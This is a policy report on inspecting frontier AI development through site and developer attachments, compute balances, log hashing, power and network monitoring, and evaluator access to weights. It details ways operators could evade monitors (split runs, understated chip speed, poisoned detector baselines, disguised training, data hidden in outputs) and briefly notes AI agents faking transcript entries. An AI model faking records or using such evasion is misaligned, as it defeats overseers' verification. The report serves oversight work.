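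*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari at Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. An international organization supplied the inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases under multilateral treaties and 4.9 percent under bilateral treaties, where the two states inspected each other 95 percent of the time. The researchers see a strong precedent for a new international AI inspectorate. The figures support this less strongly than the tenfold ratio suggests, because even the multilateral treaties used such inspectors in less than half of cases, and one treaty can contribute several mechanisms.

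Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of sources such as power and chip sales. Inspectors would also visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data showed an anomaly. Their proposal leaves the terms of access for later work.

### Four possible units

An attachment could cover a data center, a developer, a training run or a model. How well each option works depends on the situation.

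| Unit | Training across several sites | Cloud data center with many customers | Capacity rented abroad | Model copied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Shows only part of the run | Covers the building, but exposes other customers | Works if the host country agrees | Loses the model when it leaves |
| Developer | Covers the whole run | Covers the developer's jobs but gives no right to enter | Covers records but not the building | Covers copies the developer controls |
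| Training run | Covers every site it names | Leaves other customers alone | Needs the host's consent each time | Ends before most copying starts |
| Model | Starts too late to govern the training | Says little about the building | Covers the model if someone can find it | Covers all copies, but only on paper |

A data center is the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear plant. It is a fixed site that inspectors can enter, and a size threshold can decide which sites count. American nuclear rules also use a threshold. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, a facility can be any location licensed to hold more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material.

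A developer can complicate inspection by spreading its work across sites. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, divided equally among three sites. The draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit the run, but inspectors at each site would see only 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft permits under monitoring. The draft partly solves this by treating chips as one cluster, wherever they are, if their owner networks them to work together. But a cluster in three cities has no single building or landlord, so an attachment for it would in practice be several documents.

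Shared buildings cause a different problem, because a cloud provider may rent chips in one hall to an AI developer, a hospital and a bank. An attachment that let evaluators read everything on the machines would expose patients' records to people who came to check a training run. The provider can usually show who rented which chips and for how long, but it may not know what a customer computed. The draft treaty could make shared buildings more common, because owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

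Developer-level documents avoid most of this and fit the way American policy is developing. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum standards, and counts three states that already have laws on such frameworks. A home government can order a developer to hand over records of its work abroad, but it cannot send inspectors into a foreign data center without the host country's permission. Scher and colleagues discuss a similar case, where a company in one country employs someone in a second country who operates chips in a third. Their rules on banned research would make each government responsible for the part within its borders.

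The training run, the unit used in OpenAI's agreement with METR, is precise but a poor basis for a permanent document because developers decide where one run ends and the next begins. The draft treaty limits further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. A company could split 3 × 10²³ FLOP of this training into four runs of 7.5 × 10²² each and stay under the limit unless the rules added the runs together.

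A model attachment would cover the model itself, which is what people worry about. But anyone with the weights can make another copy, and the developer cannot list copies that a thief has made or that strangers have downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above their 10²⁴ limit. They do not think governments could stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

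### Dividing the subject

The most workable arrangement would have separate attachments for sites and developers. A site attachment would cover physical access to the halls, chips, network and meters, and the provider's record of who rented what. A developer attachment would cover logs, code, checkpoints, weights and interviews with staff, wherever the company keeps them. For each large run, the developer would send a short notice naming the sites it will use. A general part shared by all the attachments would set out the definitions, thresholds, confidentiality rules and dispute procedure.

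The general part could also state how thorough the checking must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four assurance levels, from a time-limited system audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Each developer attachment would then only need to name a level.

Writing one attachment for each data center and one for each developer would keep the number of documents manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five leading AI companies. If all five used the same 20 data centers, this approach would require 25 attachments, while a separate document for each pairing of developer and data center would require 100. Evaluators could also compare a developer's account of its chip use with the data center owner's.

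With this division, the developer and the cloud provider can each say that the other was supposed to keep a missing record, so the general part has to assign every type of record to one of them. Some cloud providers also build models that compete with their customers' models. An evaluator who holds both companies' records would learn things that neither would tell the other, and might need a separate team for each.

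Site records may also reveal little about what an existing model is doing. A hall full of busy chips looks much the same whether the model is answering customers or helping to design its successor. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. For the second check, evaluators would depend heavily on the developer's logs.

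Neither kind of attachment covers unidentified developers or sites. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, thinks it may be very feasible to track the ten largest data centers and the ten most capable models, but much harder to track the top hundred.

### Who would sign

The choice of signatory determines what an evaluator can do after a refusal.

| Signatory | What it controls | What happens if it breaks the terms |
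|---|---|---|
| State | Companies and buildings in its territory, through its laws | Other states can complain or impose sanctions |
| National institute | Its own testing staff, unless a law gives it more | Little, unless a regulator can act |
| International network of institutes | Shared methods | Nothing |
| Developer | Its staff, logs and weights | A contract claim, bad publicity, or a fine if a law applies |
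| Cloud provider | The building, the machines and the rental records | A contract claim, or a fine if a law applies |

In the nuclear system, the state signs and then binds the operator through a license. Governments have similar leverage over AI companies. American export controls put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of use for several weeks in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A government that can do this could also make access for evaluators a condition of releasing or exporting a model. A written attachment would also give the company some protection. ARI complains that the Trump administration has been holding up releases on unspecified criteria.

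A national institute is a natural counterpart because it can employ experts and protect secrets. OpenAI, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, points out that the American government has classified intelligence and secure computers that no company can match. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with so few leading companies, assessments run by the government could be faster and more independent than those run by a new private industry. But developers work with the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by agreement, as they do with the British one. An institute's signature would create little more than a contract unless a law backed it.

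An institute also has to hire people who can read the logs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The national institutes work together in a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It coordinates research and testing methods but has no power to inspect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a path from this network to trial inspections of data centers. A more immediate job for the network would be to publish a model attachment. National regulators could then adopt the same headings, so a developer with offices in several countries would not have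 to negotiate each attachment from scratch.

The companies should sign too, although nuclear operators do not. A developer controls the accounts and keys that evaluators need, and a cloud provider controls entry to the data center. If only the developer signed, it would be promising access to a building it does not own. Each company could sign the part it can carry out, with a regulator as the other party.

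If an attachment required the companies' consent, they could keep evaluators out by refusing to sign. The regulator therefore needs the power to impose terms when talks fail, as the European Commission can when it demands access to a model. A purely private agreement can still be useful, but an evaluator who sues for breach of contract will have trouble proving how much money the missing logs were worth, and a court order to hand them over may come long after the run has finished.

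### Keeping up with new models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If talks on an attachment for Opus 5 had begun on its release date and met the nuclear target of 90 days, the attachment would have taken effect on 22 October, a month after Opus 5.5 came out. If the talks took as long as the British safeguards arrangements took to reach draft form, a developer releasing a model every 60 days would bring out seven more before the talks ended. Talks that begin at release also start too late for evaluators who want to observe training.

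The negotiated text therefore cannot name particular models. It has to describe records and places by what they do, for example "the system that assigns jobs to chips", so it still applies when the developer buys different software. Details that change quickly belong in a schedule that the developer updates by notice.

| Part | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| General part | Definitions, kinds of access, confidentiality, disputes, default access | Both sides agree |
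| Site attachment | Halls, network, meters, places for cameras or instruments | Both sides agree, before building work where possible |
| Developer attachment | Systems that hold logs, code and weights; rules for interviews | Both sides agree by a short deadline, or the regulator decides |
| Schedule | Current models, runs, sites, software versions and contacts | The developer's notice takes effect at once |

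A notice should be able to add access or replace a system with an equivalent one, but not take access away. Otherwise a developer could reduce access by notice, as Iran tried to do by letter with Code 3.1. The list of facilities that the IAEA updates by itself is a partial precedent.

The draft treaty has several similar provisions. For a monitored training run, the technical body approves a set of small changes in advance, so the developer does not have to stop and ask each time. The head of the body can change urgent items, such as the compute limits, immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. An AI regulator could use a 30-day rule to demand a new kind of record after an accident, and the developer could object before the demand became permanent.

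Some deadlines in the draft would not suit models. Countries would update their registers of chip clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, which is reasonable for heavy equipment in known buildings. But a register of models updated every 90 days could omit a new model, such as Opus 5.5, for most of a quarter.

Some changes may happen too fast for notice afterwards to be enough. Brundage suggests that a dangerous step in AI development, such as switching off a safety feature that slows down automated research, could conceivably take hours, minutes or seconds. A monthly visit would come too late. The general part would have to require either a continuous record of certain settings or notice from the developer before it changes them.

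### Access before anyone signs

The AI version also needs default rules that apply until an attachment is agreed, as nuclear safeguards have in ad hoc inspection. These could take effect when a developer or site crosses the size threshold. The company would have to preserve its records, declare its large runs and the sites it uses, and let evaluators visit those sites. Evaluators could read what the company's own safety and security staff can read and test models on the company's premises, but could not take weights away. The default access should be somewhat broader than a typical attachment allows, so that the company has a reason to negotiate.

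Under the draft treaty's much harsher default, an owner must switch off a cluster's chips if the technical body cannot verify what the cluster is doing. This would encourage owners to settle quickly, but in a shared building a hospital could lose the computers it uses there because another customer was arguing with inspectors. Suspending only the disputed run would put the pressure on the company running it.

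A default based on declarations would miss undeclared sites, as ad hoc inspection does. Scher and colleagues propose challenge inspections of suspicious sites within 24 hours, up to 20 a year in each country. But the council that orders them would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so as written, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would avoid this by letting an anomaly in the monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, though governments would first have to agree on what counts as an anomaly.

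### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, an input that a few governments can deny to everyone else. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Brundage replies that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because one company, TSMC, makes most advanced chips and another, ASML, makes the machines TSMC depends on.

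Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, and their point about algorithms is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After three years of such progress, the same chips could reach the same ability in about 27 days. The draft treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research. Without those restrictions, the threshold at which a site needs an attachment would have to fall regularly, and the number of sites covered would grow until inspectors could not visit them all.

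The objection is weaker for attachments that cover companies regulators already know. Horowitz and Kahn are criticizing a system for keeping a technology out of other countries' hands. An attachment for a known data center needs an address, a responsible company and records that someone can check, whether or not chips are scarce. The models Horowitz and Kahn prefer for governing AI are standards bodies and agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which itself inspects factories.

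They also stress that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make the related point that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present. A site attachment cannot settle whether a capability is dangerous, but it can help establish how much computing a developer used and where. Evaluators working under the developer attachment would judge the model itself. New equipment may make the site checks less intrusive. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centers within a few years, using special monitoring hardware and a jointly trusted data center for private computations.

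Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, is more concerned with enforcement. The IAEA can report a violation but cannot punish it, and powerful states can protect their allies. After the chemical weapons inspectorate found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. Brundage, who favors an international agency for AI, concedes a similar limit in the case of Iran, where the bombing went ahead even though few people doubted the IAEA's main findings.

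Domestic attachments are less prone to this problem, because a regulator can fine a company or withhold a license without asking the Security Council. The problem returns when a government wants to shield its own developer. A Chinese regulator could enforce an attachment against a Chinese company, but American officials would learn only what the regulator told them, unless an inspector they trusted could also read the site's records.

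## Specifying access to training clusters and their logs

The records a trusted inspector would need to read depend on the rule. The rule assumed here is that a developer must declare every training run above a compute threshold and have the resulting model tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses compute thresholds as a proxy because the field does not yet understand AI safety well enough to define a more direct rule.

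The cluster in the following draft is invented. It has 100,000 chips, eight to a server, in 12,500 servers that are all in one building. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. The developer owns the building, so one company signs both the site attachment and the developer attachment.

### Choosing the evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper for the research organization RAND, divide the problem into four checks:

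- The operator really did the work it declared, in the way it described.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the rule.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large cluster that they have not declared.

A cluster attachment can help with all of these except hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will target the weakest check. They also suggest applying half the overall threshold to each check, since an operator could otherwise split a forbidden run between a declared cluster and a hidden one.

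They then describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle perform all four checks without the others.

| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Early versions exist but are probably hackable; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with the declared work | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
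| Sensors such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with declared work that trusted chips partly rerun | Would fit existing chips, but needs separate trusted clusters and more research |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Ready to set up; the effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Simple, with precedents; the effect depends on how well people lie |
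| National intelligence | Evidence that governments collect themselves | Possible without consent; hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but they expect a determined operator could get around the three technical layers until research advances. The chip layer has had one small trial, in which the UK AI Security Institute used chip security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

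Krawec's mapping of 24 IAEA tools works in the other direction, from existing tools to possible AI versions. It sorts the tools by whether their information comes from the state, the IAEA's own activities, or elsewhere. It then considers whether a version for model development or computing hardware is technically, institutionally and politically feasible, and how soon it could be ready.

Krawec gives a high rating to a public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments. The IAEA's version collects new items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard them. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec gives voluntary reporting by developers a medium rating because it depends on their willingness to report. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not remove the need for external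 oversight.

The hardware inventory is the most useful of these tools for a cluster attachment, though Krawec rates it low. A news database might show that a company has bought 100,000 chips, but not whether they are in the declared racks. A law enforcing the rule assumed here would remove the main obstacle by giving an authority the power to demand an inventory.

### Design information

The operator would start by providing a floor plan showing the halls, racks, doors and cable routes. Evaluators could use it to choose places for meters and cameras, then walk through the building to check the plan. The walk matters more than the plan because the operator could have left a room off the plan.

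A chip list would give the serial number and rack position of every chip, including spares and chips sent for repair. Inspectors could use it to calculate the total computing power available, but not to find chips that the operator never listed.

The network diagram would show which chips can work on the same training run. Chips that train a large model together exchange results constantly, so they need fast links. If a hall declared for serving customers had fast links to the training hall, evaluators could ask why. The diagram would also show every line out of the building, but not the traffic on it.

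Power drawings would show the feeds, transformers, batteries and generators. Without them, an evaluator would not know whether a meter on the main feed measured the whole load. An undeclared generator could supply a hidden hall, and evaluators might find it only by noticing its fuel deliveries or noise.

Operators already need these documents to build and run a site. Some proposals would require them to give the documents to outside evaluators and let the evaluators check them against the building, but no such duty exists.

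### Checking chips at random

Evaluators could not check 100,000 chips at every visit, but they could check a random sample. Suppose 1 percent of the chips differ from the list, because the operator has moved 1,000 of them to another building. The probability that 300 random checks find at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This result depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing and barely on the size of the cluster. If the operator had moved only 100 chips, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of finding a missing one, and evaluators would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

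The 300 chips should come from different servers as far as possible, because an operator removing chips would probably move whole servers. Opening 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would be quicker and would cover 304 chips. But if 1 percent of the servers were missing, a sample of 38 would include one only about 32 percent of the time.

Evaluators also need to sample from both the list and the hall. If they pick serial numbers from the list and look for those chips in the hall, they can find missing chips but not undeclared ones. To find undeclared chips, they have to pick rack positions in the hall and check whether the chips there are on the list. They also need to read the serial numbers from the hardware, because the operator's software could report false ones.

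If each check took one evaluator 20 minutes, 300 checks would take 100 hours, or 12.5 person-days. IAEA inspectors routinely count and identify fuel assemblies in a similar way. Baker and colleagues propose inspections of AI chips to verify that nobody has sent them to undeclared data centers, but there appears to be no public trial of one.

### A compute balance

A fuel plant balances kilograms of uranium. A cluster could balance chip-hours, where one chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. In a 30-day month, the invented cluster has:

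100,000 chips × 720 hours = 72 million chip-hours

72 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The operator might account for the month as follows.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 46,000,000 |
| Answering customers' requests | 14,500,000 |
| Tests and small experiments | 5,200,000 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 2,400,000 |
| Idle | 3,180,000 |
| **Total explained** | **71,280,000** |
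| **Unexplained** | **720,000** |

The unexplained 1 percent is equivalent to 1,000 chips running all month, which at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than twice the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It is also about a quarter of the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

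At that rate the unexplained computing would reach 10²⁵ operations in just under four months. To keep a full year's total below the EU threshold, the gap would have to average less than 0.32 percent. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check, which would lower that limit to 0.16 percent. A developer with four such clusters, each with a gap of 1 percent, could pass 10²⁵ operations in a month, so its developer attachment would have to require that the gaps be added together.

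The logs therefore need to be precise. For a ten-hour job, 0.32 percent is less than two minutes. If the log rounded every job up to the next full hour, it would overstate the average job by about half an hour, or 5 percent of a ten-hour job, and the operator could use that time for something else. The attachment should require the log to record start and stop times to the second and identify the chips by serial number.

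More computation could be hidden in the explained categories than in the unexplained remainder. If the chips listed as idle were really running at full speed, they could perform 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the month, enough to pass the EU threshold. Power readings would help detect this. The idle hours correspond to about 4,400 chips, so if a busy chip uses one kilowatt more than an idle one, the site would draw about 4.4 megawatts more than expected.

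Evaluators can compare the time claimed for repairs with failure rates at other clusters. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the invented cluster would have about 1,440 failures a month. If each one put an eight-chip server out of use for a day, the total would be about 280,000 chip-hours, far below the 2.4 million in the table. The operator would need to explain the rest, perhaps with records of planned maintenance.

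Chip-hours can also balance when the number of operations does not, because chips rarely reach their peak speed and an operator can understate the speed they achieved. Suppose the declared training run achieved 40 percent of peak, but the operator reported 35 percent. The run would have needed only seven eighths of the 46 million chip-hours, leaving 5.75 million for hidden work. At 40 percent of peak, those hours would provide about 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the table would look the same. Baker and colleagues list estimating the achievable speed for a given workload as an unsolved research problem.

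Nuclear inspectors who doubt a closing inventory can measure the material again, but evaluators checking last month's chip-hours have to rely on records made at the time.

### Records and how long to keep them

| Record | What it would show | What it would miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | Which job used which chips, and when | Work started outside the scheduler; jobs with false descriptions | Large clusters keep these for their own use; their use as evidence against the operator is a proposal |
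| Power log | How hard each group of racks was working | What the chips were computing | Meters are common; detection of training with a facility meter exists only in simulation |
| Network log | Traffic between chips and out of the building | Results that nobody sends out, or that someone carries out on a disk | Stock exchanges use network taps; the AI versions are designs |
| Checkpoint log | When a run saved its progress, and how many steps it had completed | A run whose checkpoints the operator never logs | Developers save checkpoints routinely; OpenAI lets Apollo query selected ones |

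The checkpoint log offers the strongest test of a declared run, because evaluators can rerun part of the training from one checkpoint and see whether they arrive at the next. A 30-day run with hourly checkpoints has 720 segments. If the developer has falsified a tenth of them, a random sample of 29 will include a false one about 95 percent of the time. Rerunning 29 segments would take 4 percent as much computing as the original run, or 0.7 percent if the developer saved a checkpoint every ten minutes. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could prepare code or data to pass such partial reruns, and that researchers still need tests to detect this.

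The retention time should be based on the balance. A hidden run that used 0.32 percent of the cluster would need a year to reach the EU threshold, so evaluators may need a year of records to notice it and more time to investigate. The draft attachment sets a retention time of two years for the scheduler, power and checkpoint logs and for the chip list.

Network traffic takes up much more space. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip produces up to 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, and that the format used to send each token adds about 200 bytes. At those rates, the 14.5 million chip-hours spent on customers would generate about 21 petabytes in a month. Cankaya and colleagues consider the storage cost negligible compared with that of a data center, but the traffic also contains customers' private conversations. Under the draft, the operator keeps the traffic for 90 days, long enough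 for evaluators to question one month's balance, and may then delete it unless an inquiry is open.

### Authentic logs and true logs

Evaluators need a way to check that nobody has edited a log since the operator wrote it. One solution uses a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file and that changes if any character does. For each new log entry, the software calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all earlier entries. The site could send the latest hash to the evaluators every ten minutes. If the operator later changed an entry from March, the recalculated hashes would no longer match those the evaluators already held.

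The chain protects an entry only after its hash has left the site. An operator could still alter entries from the last ten minutes, leave an entry out, or write a false one. If the scheduler log records that 1,000 chips were serving customers when they were actually training an undeclared model, the hashes will still match. METR found entries that AI agents had faked in the transcripts it reviewed at OpenAI, and a hash chain would have preserved those too.

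Sensors inside the chips have the same weakness. They measure power, temperature and clock speed, but the operator's software collects the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that this software could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chips do something else.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by making the operator commit to its records before it knows which ones they will check, as the IAEA's electronic mailboxes do. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by a researcher in the field, describes how this could work for network traffic:

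1. Devices on the network lines calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the evaluators.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part of it was.
3. The evaluators choose some hashes at random.
4. The operator puts the matching traffic into a secure computing room inside its own building.
5. Computers there recalculate the hashes, rerun the work and check it against the rules. Only the verdict leaves the room.

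If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding misreporting in 0.1 percent of the records, however much traffic there is. A mismatch in the rerun is harder to interpret, because a software fault could also cause it.

### Inspection points, instruments and seals

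The draft attachment would give evaluators standing access to five kinds of place in the building.

| Place | Instrument or seal | What it would show | What it would miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main power feeds | Fast power meter | The rhythm of a very large training run | Smaller runs | Simulation |
| Power cables to individual chips | Clamp-on current probe | Whether a chip is training a model | Chips without a probe | Laboratory tests on one chip |
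| Network lines out of the building | Tap that hashes traffic | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Work whose results stay inside | Design |
| Spare-chip store and unused network ports | Numbered seals | Whether anyone has opened or used them since the last visit | Anything outside the seal | The IAEA seals nuclear stores; proposed for data centers |
| Loading dock | Camera | Equipment entering or leaving | The contents of closed boxes | Ordinary security equipment; proposed as evidence |

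Researchers have tested the probes more thoroughly than the other methods. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 publicly available language models and 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it.

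They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They trained the software on three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under every disguise except "diluted LoRA", which makes small updates to an add-on to the model between long stretches of inference. The software caught that one 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator who used them would need many more chip-hours, which would be harder to hide in the balance.

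Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips' internal sensors to detect disguised training. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method averaged 98.2 percent accuracy across 20 disguises but only 43 percent on the hardest. It needs no new equipment, but the operator can forge the readings.

A different approach is to teach the software only what permitted work looks like and have it flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The software caught them all, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The model had 168 million parameters, which is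 very small by current standards.

The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor raised the alarm during 99.97 percent of the declared idle time, which an evaluator would notice. But an operator who secretly ran training during the recording could cause the monitor to treat training as permitted work. Adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 in the recording used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss every window of one kind of hidden training, in which the chip trained and ran inference side by side. The monitor still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test with known training would not have exposed the problem. The attachment should therefore let evaluators control the chips while they make the reference recording.

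Scaling up from one chip would be difficult. If 100,000 chips each gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, evaluators would receive more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but even a rate 100 times lower would mean over 100 false alarms an hour. Evaluators could respond only when many linked chips raised the alarm together, as they would in a large training run. Probing 300 random chips would not work as well as checking 300 serial numbers, because the operator could see the probes and run hidden work on other chips. Evaluators would have to fit probes to all the chips or keep moving them without warning.

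One meter on the main power feed would be much simpler. In a large run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, and the power rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested software that follows this rhythm on simulated data. With five minutes of data and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, so a meter that only records totals for billing would not work.

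The best way to hide training was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This concealed training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests on a real chip, an operator who varied the work needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model.

These results do not help much with the 1 percent gap in the balance. In the simulation, the run to be detected used 90 percent of the data center's peak power. The software had to ignore four smaller training runs, each using 1.25 percent, as background. A hidden run on 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would be about the size of one of these smaller runs. Kimpson and colleagues also warn that other work with a regular cycle can trigger the detector, and they have not yet tested it on measurements from a real data center.

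Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap for the lines out of the building. It hashes the traffic. It also rewrites unused fields and evens out the timing so that the operator cannot hide messages in them. Optical splitters let the operator and the evaluators watch what the device sends, so neither has to trust the other's chips. They have not built the tap. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical line at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second.

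A hidden training run is of little use if its results cannot leave the building, but the tap would not block every way out. Answers to customers vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could encode data in those variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits a second for a cluster of 200,000 chips, all serving customers at full capacity. At half that rate, the invented cluster could send out a one-terabyte model in under five days. Cankaya and colleagues suggest making the answers exactly reproducible so that evaluators can detect any change.

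According to the working draft on low-trust verification, operators will probably accept this equipment only if its total cost is below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent.

### Reports, visits and triggers

The draft attachment would require these reports:

- A notice before any run expected to use more than half the threshold, with its purpose, chips and planned dates.
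- A compute balance within ten days of the end of each month.
- A notice 30 days before any change to the network layout or power supply.
- A report within 24 hours if a meter or tap stops working, a hash is missing, or the unexplained share of chip-hours exceeds 0.3 percent.

None of these would reveal a run that the operator hid in the figures, but each would give evaluators a specific claim to test. They resemble the reports that states send the IAEA. No AI developer is known to send anything like the monthly balance to an outside body.

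The threshold can also determine the number of visits. An operator who moved 1,000 chips elsewhere for a secret run would need just under four months to perform 10²⁵ operations. If visits fell on random days, evaluators checked 300 chips each time, and the operator could not return the chips before the evaluators arrived, four visits a year would catch the operator about 77 percent of the time, and eight visits about 95 percent. Eight visits of 12.5 person-days each would take 100 person-days a year, twice the IAEA's ceiling for a typical reactor. Only the logs and instruments, not these visits, could reveal a secret run on chips that stayed in their racks.

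Extra visits would follow a trigger, such as a broken seal, a missing hash, an overdue balance or a day-long pattern in the power readings. A single five-minute reading should not trigger a visit. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a meter checked every five minutes would give about three false alarms a day at a compliant site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day of readings, they got only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

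After a trigger, evaluators could begin by requesting clarification. Baker and colleagues list more burdensome steps to follow an inadequate answer: a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the part in question, a temporary pause of the cluster, and partial penalties. The two sides would need to test the equipment beforehand to learn how often it fails on its own. Otherwise the operator could blame every discrepancy on a fault, or the evaluators could treat every fault as cheating. The request should also stop the operator from deleting relevant records, since the network traffic records would otherwise be deleted after 90 days, while the two sides were still exchanging letters.

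## Specifying access to model weights

Logs and power readings can show how a developer trained a model, but the rule assumed for the draft attachment also requires someone to test the trained model. An evaluator needs some access to the weights to do this, even if only by sending questions to a computer that runs the model.

Weights are the hardest item for an attachment to cover, because anyone who copies the file has the whole asset. Suppose a rod in the invented fuel plant holds 2 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent, or 80 g of uranium-235. An inspector who stole it would need more than 300 other rods, and an enrichment plant, to get a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235). The next inventory would also show that the rod was missing. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable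 disk. A line carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy it in under 14 minutes, and no inventory would show the theft because the original would still be in place.

### Six levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three groups. With black-box access they can only query the model, with grey-box access they can see or change a limited part of its workings, and with white-box access they can see all its workings. An attachment needs finer levels, because the risk of theft varies within these groups.

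| Level | What the evaluator can do | What it can reveal that the previous level misses | Added risk for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Queries through an interface | Send prompts and read answers | How the model treats ordinary users | Little more than from a paying customer |
| 2. Queries with safeguards removed | Query a version without refusals or filters | Abilities that refusals and filters hide | Harmful answers may leak |
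| 3. Fine-tuning through the developer | Supply examples for further training, then query the result | Abilities that prompts do not bring out | A deliberately weakened version exists |
| 4. Reading activations | See the numbers the model calculates internally while it answers | Warning signs that do not appear in the answers | Clues to the model's architecture |
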